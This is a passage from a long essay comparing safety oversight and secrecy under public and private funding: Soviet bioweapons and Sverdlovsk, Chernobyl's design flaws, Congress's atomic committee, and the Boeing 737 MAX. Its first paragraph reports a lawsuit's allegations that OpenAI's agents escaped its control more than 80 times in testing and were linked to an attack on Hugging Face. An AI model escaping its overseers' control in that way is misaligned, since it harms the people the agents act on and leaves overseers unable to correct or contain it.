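The Hugging Face attack became public within weeks rather than decades, largely because the victim noticed it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but if they are true, outsiders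 still depend on OpenAI to tell them about any incident that had no victim to report it.

### Private companies with state secrets

A company that works for the state can have both classified information and trade secrets. DuPont had little commercial reason for secrecy at Hanford because it did not plan to stay in the bomb business. Frontier AI companies have a stronger one. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and all four also sell commercial products whose workings they want to hide from competitors.

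At such a company, a dangerous test result on a military project could be classified while the training method behind it was a trade secret. Separate exemptions from records requests would then cover the result and the method. An employee could not safely give the result to a journalist, and a court could order the company to produce its own files but might be unable to release classified ones. SB 53 allows for this combination by letting companies redact their published safety plans to protect both national security and trade secrets.

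The state can also impose secrecy on private work it did not fund. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can rule that privately generated nuclear information is Restricted Data, and federal agencies can have patent applications kept secret. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) criticized this patent system for having developed in wartime and operating "without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny". AI research has no equivalent of Restricted Data. So unless a government contract or a secrecy order applies, a frontier company's safety findings stay secret until the company releases them or a court or regulator obtains them.

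## Biopreparat and Chernobyl

The neighbours of Hanford and Washington Works eventually got the records by suing or by using the Freedom of Information Act, but Soviet citizens could do neither. Their government funded, built, ran and inspected dangerous technologies, and it also controlled the courts and the press. That makes it hard to tell whether state money, dictatorship or secrecy was to blame when something went wrong. Two cases help a little. The Soviet biological weapons program can be compared with an American one that was also funded by the state, and investigators have pieced together who knew about the Chernobyl reactor's faults and when.

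### Why a failing program got more money

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons around 1928. By the late 1960s the work was going badly. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories largely kept genetics out of Soviet laboratories until 1964. Most senior officers also thought nuclear weapons were far more useful than biological ones. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that one of the program's scientists later claimed the military command had considered closing the program.

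Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program at the end of 1971. On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators took them out.

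In their 2012 history of the program, Zilinskas and Leitenberg credit its expansion largely to two men. General Yefim Smirnov ran the program and wanted to save it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet biology was far behind. He supposedly said that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons.

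The state refinanced a disappointing program instead of closing it, which is partly a case of the soft budget constraint, but sunk costs had little to do with the decision. Soviet scientists had only one possible funder, so they offered it what it wanted most. In a country with other sources of money, Ovchinnikov could have taken his ten drugs to a company or a foundation.

Fear of the United States also mattered. Former weapons scientists remembered compulsory KGB briefings where they heard that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. The FBI and the Army had encouraged this belief by feeding the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research from 1965. Even after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, a double agent kept reporting a secret American program until mid-1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012)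 quotes the two historians' suggestion that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work. But Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it did not affect the decision to break the treaty.

### A drug company as cover

The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in 1973, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. It looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, but it reported to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Its scientists used genetic engineering to look for more effective strains of bacteria and viruses, under one program for weapons against people and another for weapons against animals and crops. The Communist Party and the government authorised the work by joint decrees in 1973, 1981 and 1985, and no legislature debated the funding.

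Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat's size comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, its first deputy director, who left for the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat made up more than half of the Soviet biological weapons program (Alibek, 1999, *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*).

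These numbers are hard to reconcile with other accounts. Leitenberg counts only 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program, including those of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, so perhaps 16,000 people worked on weapons. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles. Its bombers could have carried germ weapons to Europe, China and Alaska, but not to the rest of the United States. Alibek is probably most reliable on Biopreparat itself, since even its managers were not cleared to know about high-level military decisions.

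By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. It also had seven or eight reserve plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order. Genetic engineering had justified the program's expansion, but after almost two decades its stockpiles still contained only unmodified bacteria and viruses. Few people were in a position to complain, because the program was illegal and therefore more secret than the nuclear one, and because the Politburo left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence.

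### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The anthrax had escaped from Compound 19, which belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat. The military did not tell the civilian authorities. Dawn reports that hospital officials heard only that they should prepare for some kind of infectious disease.

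Soviet officials blamed meat from sick animals. Posters warned people about uninspected meat, and officials at road checkpoints seized and burned it. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States. They counted 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths.

Documents at the National Security Archive show that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first doubted the American view that the anthrax came from a military leak. After years of requests, he took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and again in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) started from a list of 68 dead people whose families the Russian government was compensating. The researchers compared the list with gravestones, interviews and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three people who had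 probably not had anthrax and added an unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.

They knew where 66 of these 77 patients lived and worked, and inferred where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty lived in or had been in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended a military reserve course that began inside the strip on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever during the rest of the month, and tainted meat would not have made people ill along the wind's path.

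Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. The filter story is plausible, but his estimate of deaths looks much too high. At a ceramics factory almost 3 kilometres downwind, 1 to 2 per cent of workers fell ill, and the same rate across the whole city would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

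The secrecy probably increased the death toll. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, two days after the leak, and others fell ill as late as mid-May. Doctors gave antibiotics to patients' households and later vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. If the military had told doctors about the leak at once, they could have given antibiotics to everyone downwind before most of the victims had symptoms.

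### How the concealment ended

Western newspapers reported the outbreak in early 1980, but only a defector could describe the program behind it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989. (Zilinskas dates his defection to March and Leitenberg to late October.) American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government about the program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Leitenberg adds that military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts maintained that the work was defensive.

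Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, admitted as president of Russia in 1992 that the program had existed. That May, a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. This admission took 13 years, compared with about 40 for Hanford's iodine releases. It came sooner because the harm was harder to overlook, not because Soviet officials were more honest than American ones. Anthrax kills within days, and many people died in one district, whereas people near Hanford developed common illnesses years later.

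In September 1992 Russia promised to let British and American officials into its military laboratories, but talks on the details ended in 1996 without success. Three of those laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote. Russia generally did open civilian institutes that received American money, according to the GAO report *Biological Weapons*. These institutes needed foreign help because Biopreparat had stopped funding them, while the Ministry of Defence still funded the military laboratories. The loss of state funding probably made the civilian institutes more willing to accept visitors, though the military ones may also have had more to hide.

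### The American program

The United States had also run a biological weapons program for about 25 years, with public money and largely in secret. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced the weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins. The government destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the program as having just reached fruition when Nixon renounced the weapons.

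This is strong evidence against the idea that state funding by itself sustained the Soviet program. A government that is a weapon's only funder can stop paying without anyone else's agreement, even when the weapon works and most of the money has already been spent.

The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The weapons had become controversial in the late 1960s, and activists were campaigning against them. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson, then an outside adviser to the government, with persuading Nixon to give up toxins too. Some of these influences had no Soviet equivalent, because hardly anyone in Moscow outside the Soviet program knew enough about it to argue against it.

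The two governments also had different military reasons for their decisions about germ weapons. The Soviet General Staff believed it was behind the United States in nuclear weapons, and it worried about a war with China. An American president could give up germ weapons more easily because he had a stronger nuclear arsenal. But many Soviet officers thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and they lost the argument within a very small group. Secrecy therefore seems to explain at least some of the difference.

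### A reactor that sped up when its water boiled

The Chernobyl power station in Ukraine had four reactors of a Soviet type called the RBMK. In an ordinary reactor, the chain reaction depends on slowing neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Most Western reactors use water both to slow the neutrons and to carry off heat, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons, and the cooling water absorbs some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and makes more heat and steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and this effect a positive void coefficient.

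The designers calculated that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. In fact the loss of water could speed up the reaction by four or five times the amount needed to put it beyond control. This appears in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reprints the findings of a Soviet commission. (The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, is the United Nations' nuclear agency.)

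The control rods had a separate flaw. Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, except for 1.25 metres underneath the graphite. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rods also took 18 seconds to enter the core fully.

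According to the commission, the void coefficient was high because the designers wanted to get more energy out of each load of fuel. A new RBMK contained extra absorbers that kept the coefficient low. Operators removed them as the fuel burned, because a reactor with fewer absorbers can keep running on more depleted fuel. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the coefficient was slightly negative with 211 extra absorbers and strongly positive with 32.

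Other choices favoured steady output or quick construction. An early design had 68 emergency rods with absorbers that spanned the full height of the core, but Chernobyl's Unit 4 had 24, with absorbers two metres shorter. The designers also wanted the reactor to reduce power gradually in most emergencies, so that the plant could keep supplying the grid. When officials compared three reactor types for Chernobyl in the 1960s, the RBMK came out worst on engineering and economic grounds, but they chose it because the equipment was easier to get.

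Unit 4 also lacked a full containment, the strong sealed building that had become common in other countries. It had separate sealed compartments instead, and the one around the core could withstand the steam from two fuel channels bursting at once. Steam from more than two could lift the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid. Soviet rules allowed this arrangement, and the designers had not considered an accident in which many channels burst. The commission thought there had been too little research to say whether a full containment would have greatly reduced the damage.

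### Ten years of warnings

| | What engineers found or proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | A fuel channel failed at the Leningrad plant and radioactive material escaped | The official account blamed a manufacturing defect, and staff at other plants did not learn the real cause |
| 1976 | The institute that oversaw the reactor's science called for a faster emergency shutdown system | Plants installed one only after 1986 |
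| February 1977 | The chief designer proposed inserting short rods from below in an emergency, to offset the rod flaw | Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, went without the change |
| Late 1983 | Start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania, and at Unit 4 itself, showed the rod flaw | The chief designer promised a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise, but nobody imposed it |

The 1977 proposal suggests the chief designer suspected the rod flaw six years before the tests confirmed it. Most people who knew about the flaw apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

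Almost all of them arose together in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The operators at Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps if the plant lost electricity. The plant should have proved this safety feature before the unit entered service in 1983. The reactor had run at half power for about 11 hours. Its power then fell almost to nothing, for reasons that are still unclear, and the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. Xenon, the by-product that had stopped the first Hanford reactor in 1944, was absorbing neutrons, so the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to compensate.

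They began the test anyway. As the turbine slowed, the pumps pushed less water through the core and more of it turned to steam. Then the emergency shutdown sent the control rods into the core. Power surged, fuel channels burst, and the steam lifted the reactor's lid. The IAEA's advisers say nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that the descending rods were probably decisive.

The Soviet government reported 31 deaths, 203 other cases of acute radiation sickness and the evacuation of 135,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that the accident would eventually cause up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposures. A year later Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 deaths in a much larger population. As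 with the fallout from Nevada, most of the disagreement is about how many people to count and how much cancer small doses cause.

### Who got the blame

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators for an extremely unlikely series of violations. They did not mention the flaw in the control rods, and the IAEA's advisers accepted most of their account. Western analysts then worked out that the rods might have made the accident worse, and Soviet experts acknowledged this in 1987.

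In 1992 the advisers shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. Several of the operators' supposed violations were not against the rules. No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, for example, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. The operators did break the rule on how much control-rod capacity to keep in the core. But they probably didn't know the figure at the time, because the computer that calculated it took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 metres from the control desk. No one had told them either that breaking this rule made the void coefficient more dangerous. The advisers still criticised them severely for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned.

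### Money, dictatorship or secrecy

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny expect public employees to do little cost-cutting, but the RBMK's designers are a clear exception. Although they had no shareholders, they worked for ministries with production targets, which saving fuel helped to meet. A private owner would have wanted the same saving. State money therefore didn't remove the pressure to economise at the expense of safety.

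It also didn't prevent the state from fixing the reactors. Within six weeks of the accident, officials had announced the main remedies, including more absorbers and limits on raising the control rods. Plants later switched to fuel with more uranium-235, which made the reactors less economical than the designers had wanted. Engineers had proposed several of these changes years earlier and money was not the obstacle, but nobody with the power to insist on the changes had done so.

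The safety regulator was poorly placed to challenge the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. It was a division of that ministry until 1984, and the IAEA's advisers found that it was still not effective by 1986. A government can fund a reactor and have a separate body inspect it, but a dictatorship makes it harder for that body to be truly independent, because its inspectors cannot appeal to a court, an opposition party or a newspaper when a ministry ignores them.

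Secrecy made the weak regulation more dangerous. The Chernobyl operators did not know why the Leningrad reactor had failed in 1975. By contrast, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an investor-owned plant in Pennsylvania, led to far-reaching changes in American training and procedures. American utilities also faced an outside regulator, lawsuits and a free press, so private ownership alone does not explain the changes.

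The source of funding probably mattered more to Biopreparat than to Chernobyl. No investor could have expected a return from an illegal weapon, and scientists who depended on one funder had a strong reason to propose such weapons. At Chernobyl, an inspector with the power to keep Unit 4 shut in 1983 until somebody fixed the RBMK's control rods would have made more difference than a different source of money.

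## Who could call a halt: Congress's atomic committee and Boeing's board

Chernobyl's inspectors had nobody outside the government to turn to when a ministry ignored them. In the United States, elected legislators supervised the nuclear program, and directors elected by shareholders supervise companies. Both legislators and directors should be able to stop dangerous work. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program from 1946 to 1977, mostly used its powers to speed it up. According to a lawsuit by Boeing's shareholders, the company's directors had no regular way of finding out whether its airliners were safe.

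### A committee with no rivals

During the war a few senior legislators had approved money for the bomb without telling their colleagues, which may have influenced the committee's design. The committee had nine members from each house, and all legislation on atomic energy went to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which considered the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence agencies, it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to write legislation. When the House and Senate passed different versions of one of its bills, its members also negotiated the compromise.

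The Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also promoted and regulated commercial reactors. By law it had to keep the congressional committee "fully and currently informed". From 1951 it had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait 30 days before acting, and by the early 1960s the committee was authorising its entire budget. Walker (1992) notes in *Containing the Atom* that the commission answered to only one congressional committee, so it could not play one off against another as agencies usually did.

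The committee also kept secrets from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it stored them. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

### Why the overseer became a promoter

In 1956 two of the committee's Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill ordering the commission to build six nuclear power plants, each of a different design. The commission objected that private industry should take the lead. The House narrowly defeated the bill, but the committee kept pressing for faster development and often complained that the commission's licensing rules were holding reactors back.

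Part of the explanation is that members believed the country needed nuclear power and had to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who wrote the standard early study of the committee, thought its "positive sense of mission" set it apart more than its unusual structure did. Secrecy protected that mission from criticism, because few other legislators knew enough to argue. A bigger nuclear program also made the committee more important, which gave even doubtful members some reason to support expansion.

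Public money alone doesn't explain this, because the House Appropriations Committee also had a say in the commission's funding and regarded the Joint Committee as an irresponsible newcomer. Appropriators had to weigh reactors against everything else the government might buy, while the Joint Committee was responsible only for atomic energy. Green and Rosenthal found that the Joint Committee refused budget ceilings that ruled out projects it wanted. They were almost certain that the country would have spent much less on atomic energy if ordinary committees had overseen it.

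### The accident study that nobody published

In 1957, while Congress was considering a law to insure reactor owners against a catastrophe, the committee asked the commission how bad an accident could be. WASH-740, a report by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that the worst case would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The scientists could only guess at the odds, which they put between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The law, which Congress passed with little debate, provided up to $500 million of government cover for an accident, on top of $60 million from private insurers.

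The law's cover for new plants was due to end in 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the commission would update the study before requesting an extension. A commissioner said it would. Some officials expected the update to produce better numbers, since engineers had learned a lot about reactors since the original study.

But reactors had also become much larger. Brookhaven estimated that if the safety systems failed and the containment building broke open, an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion in damage. An early estimate was 45,000 deaths, though Brookhaven's scientists soon decided to leave casualties out. A consulting firm studied 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor per year. Wellock (2021),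 in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, points out that at that rate 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. The firm believed the real risk was lower but had too little data to prove it.

The commission was in an awkward position because opponents of nuclear power would quote the worst case, but a reassuring study would suggest that reactor owners didn't need government insurance. Commissioner John Palfrey wanted to publish. He argued that the commission was treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations while saying it was too big for the companies that built and ran reactors to bear. The commission had also consulted industry representatives, who wanted the findings kept from the public.

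In June 1965 the commission told the committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was even less likely than people had thought in 1957 but that the damage could be "substantially more". Holifield had already approved a draft, so he had agreed to a vague answer to his own question. When an activist asked for the new study, Palfrey, who had by then accepted the decision, replied that no new report existed.

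Congress extended the law by a large majority. The missing damage estimate of $17 billion was directly relevant to that vote, since the $560 million of cover would have paid for only about 3 per cent of it. Walker thinks that engineers lost little, because the update's data were hardly better than the original's. That is probably true for engineers, but not for people deciding whether to accept a reactor nearby.

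The commission later refused to give the update to Senator Mike Gravel. It released the documents in 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. By then it had commissioned a new study, whose 1974 draft put the chance of a reactor core melting at one in 17,000 per year. Regulators had thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. According to the draft, the consequences would probably be low, but small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on.

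### How the committee lost its monopoly

New environmental laws around 1970 gave other congressional committees a reason to examine reactors. Critics argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and some members of the Joint Committee began to agree. In 1974 Congress replaced the commission with a separate safety regulator and an energy research agency. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

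Nuclear research and weapons still depended on appropriations after the committee was abolished. Legislators oversaw the work more critically, because more of them could ask questions and because the public had grown more worried about reactors. This suggests that the committee's monopoly on oversight had done more harm than state funding. But the committee was not abolished until twelve years after the two-page letter.

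### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. The position of the MAX's engines tended to push its nose up, so Boeing had added software to push it back down. The software relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings that led the software to force the nose down. Boeing had not properly explained the system to pilots or regulators.

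In September 2020 the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published an investigation of the MAX's design. They described intense pressure to catch up with a new model from Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and a countdown clock in a conference room used by the MAX team. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to play down the new software. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

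Boeing spent about $43 billion between 2013 and early 2019 buying back its own shares, a practice that returns cash to shareholders and raises earnings per share. Connecting the software to a second sensor would have cost a tiny fraction of that. The buybacks don't show that Boeing cut any particular safety measure to pay for them, but they are strong evidence that it could afford a safer design.

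Neither investors nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, called a halt after the first crash. Boeing's share price reached a record on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the unchanged software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and other governments followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, and the aircraft did not carry American passengers again until the end of 2020.

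### What directors owe

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where a 1996 decision known as *Caremark* requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main legal and safety risks to them. They also must not knowingly ignore the system's warnings. To hold directors liable, shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor oversight. Judges therefore often call this "possibly the most difficult theory" in company law, a description the law firm Sidley quotes in *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight in Wake of Boeing*.

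The duty became more demanding in 2019. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the company's directors because they apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice-cream maker, so the directors could not leave it entirely to managers. In *Max Oversight Duties*, Shapira (2022) argues that judges have since become more willing to apply this label to other risks.

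Two public pension funds led the case against Boeing's directors. The claim in such a suit belongs to the company, whose directors normally decide whether to pursue it. The shareholders therefore had to convince the court that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability and couldn't be trusted with that decision. They had a legal right to inspect company records, and Boeing gave them more than 630,000 pages.

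In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let the main claim against the directors go ahead in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no system for reporting on aircraft safety and that it had ignored a warning sign. None of the board's five committees was responsible for safety, while several American airlines had board-level safety committees. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The board held a call on 23 November, almost four weeks after the first crash, and managers had prepared talking points for it that cast doubt on press reports about the software.

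Zurn had to accept these allegations as true at that stage, and the case never went to trial. Some are also weaker than they look. The complaint contrasted 20 FAA safety violations at Boeing between 2000 and 2020 with three at Airbus, but the FAA is Boeing's main regulator, while Airbus's main regulators are European. Airbus also has private shareholders, so investor funding alone could not explain a real difference between the two companies.

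### Who paid

The directors settled for $237.5 million, which JD Supra calls staggering. Their insurers paid Boeing the full amount, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* puts the cost of the crashes to Boeing at about $22.5 billion by 2020, so the settlement recovered roughly 1 per cent of that, or about 40 cents a share before lawyers' fees.

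None of it was for the families of the dead. Zurn calls them the crashes' primary victims but explains that company law recognises "another set of victims", Boeing and its shareholders. A shareholder suit over safety therefore depends on an accident having lowered the share price. If a company harms bystanders and nobody finds out, its shareholders have lost nothing and have no reason to sue.

The criminal case did provide money for the families. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Airlines received $1.77 billion of this and the families $500 million, or about $1.4 million for each person killed. The remaining $244 million was a fine. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

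In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The Justice Department then decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms that December. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing spent another $1.1 billion on fines, compensation for the families and safety improvements. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although many of the families objected and he disagreed that the dismissal served the public interest.

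Boeing's board had set up a safety committee more than four years before the panel blew out, and the shareholders' settlement had required the board to include directors with safety experience. Better-informed directors may have prevented other failures, but they could not check whether workers on the production line had put the bolts back.

The Joint Committee was much better placed than Boeing's shareholders to prevent an accident, because it could demand secret information while a decision was still pending. The shareholders got most of their documents after 346 people had died. But nobody could sue the committee's members for ignoring a warning, and voters who knew nothing about the background of a letter could hardly punish the members for approving it. Boeing's shareholders acted late and for their own benefit, but they had a strong reason to find out what had gone wrong and a court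 that could hold the company accountable.

### Evidence from many plants and companies

Two cases can't show how often public or private owners neglect safety. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares thousands of publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. It uses official records of Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act violations and adjusts for other differences between the facilities.

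| | Public compared with private owners |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely |
| Formal enforcement against water utilities that broke the rules | 3% less likely |

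The percentages are relative, so if 10 per cent of private plants were out of compliance, about 10.9 per cent of similar public ones would be. Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern partly by politics. A town that wants to fix its waterworks may have to raise charges or taxes on its own voters, and it can lobby the regulator as one government to another. A fine also deters less when taxpayers pay it and no owner loses profit.

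However, private companies may have bought the utilities that were easiest to run, and no adjustment can fully remove that problem. Records also show only the violations that someone detected or reported. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that public owners will be more careful because they don't seek a profit, or that one part of a government will readily punish another.

Two other studies examine how financial pressure affects safety within private companies. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw matched injury records from individual workplaces to the finances of the listed companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher when companies had more debt. They also rose when cash flow fell unexpectedly and dropped after windfalls, which makes it less likely that bad management explains both the debt and the injuries. This supports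 the worry that a hard budget constraint makes struggling companies more dangerous. But injuries also reduced the companies' value, so cutting back on safety cost shareholders money too.

A company can also come under pressure when it has plenty of cash. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) compared years when companies met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with years when they missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher in the years when companies only just met or beat the forecasts. For a company that normally had 400 injuries a year, that would mean another 20 to 60. Workloads also rose in those years, and companies cut discretionary spending.

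Busy years, which could raise both profits and injuries, don't seem to explain the effect, because injuries were not also high when companies beat their forecasts comfortably. The effect was weaker where unions were stronger, where insurers charged more after injury claims, and at companies that did more business with the government. Shavell would expect the insurance result, since those companies paid more of the cost of each injury.

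Neither study compares private companies with state programs, and both count workplace injuries, which are far more common than plane crashes or reactor accidents. Boeing in the 2010s looks more like the companies Caskey and Ozel studied than those Cohn and Wardlaw studied, because it had money to spare and a schedule to meet. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor also worked to production targets, set by the state rather than by stock analysts.

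## Nuclear reactors when the money ran short

Boeing had money to spare, but nuclear projects have more often run out of it, sometimes with a reactor half built or tanks full of radioactive waste. Someone then has to decide whether to keep paying, and someone has to look after what remains. If the refinancing model is right, a single funder such as a state will tend to keep funding a bad project, while scattered investors will tend to stop. Reactors are a fairly good test of this because governments, shareholders and bondholders have all paid for plants that went badly wrong.

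### Three breeder reactors

Most reactors run on uranium-235, which is scarce. A fast breeder reactor turns the common kind of uranium into plutonium and can produce more fuel than it uses. Breeders seemed worth an expensive trial in the early 1970s because governments expected many new nuclear plants to cause a uranium shortage, but the shortage never happened.

The main American trial was the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which Congress authorised in 1970. Its estimated cost rose from $699 million to $3.6 billion, according to GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982). The Energy Department forecast that the plant would earn more than $8 billion over 25 years. GAO thought less optimistic assumptions could cut that forecast by as much as $3.6 billion, and noted that the department's cost estimate left out the plutonium needed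 to fuel the reactor.

President Jimmy Carter tried to curtail the Clinch River Breeder Reactor project in 1977. GAO ruled that officials could not use money meant for building the reactor to wind it down, and the next year Congress provided another $80 million for it. By 1983, however, Ronald Reagan's administration was trying to save the reactor from Congress. The government had spent $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion, according to GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983). The Energy Department proposed raising some of the remaining money from private lenders and shareholders, which would have eased the budget at first but might have cost the government more in the end. On 26 October the Senate voted 56 to 40 to set aside an amendment providing $1.5 billion to finish the work. GAO's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder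 Reactor Project* (1983) describes this vote as apparently the final blow.

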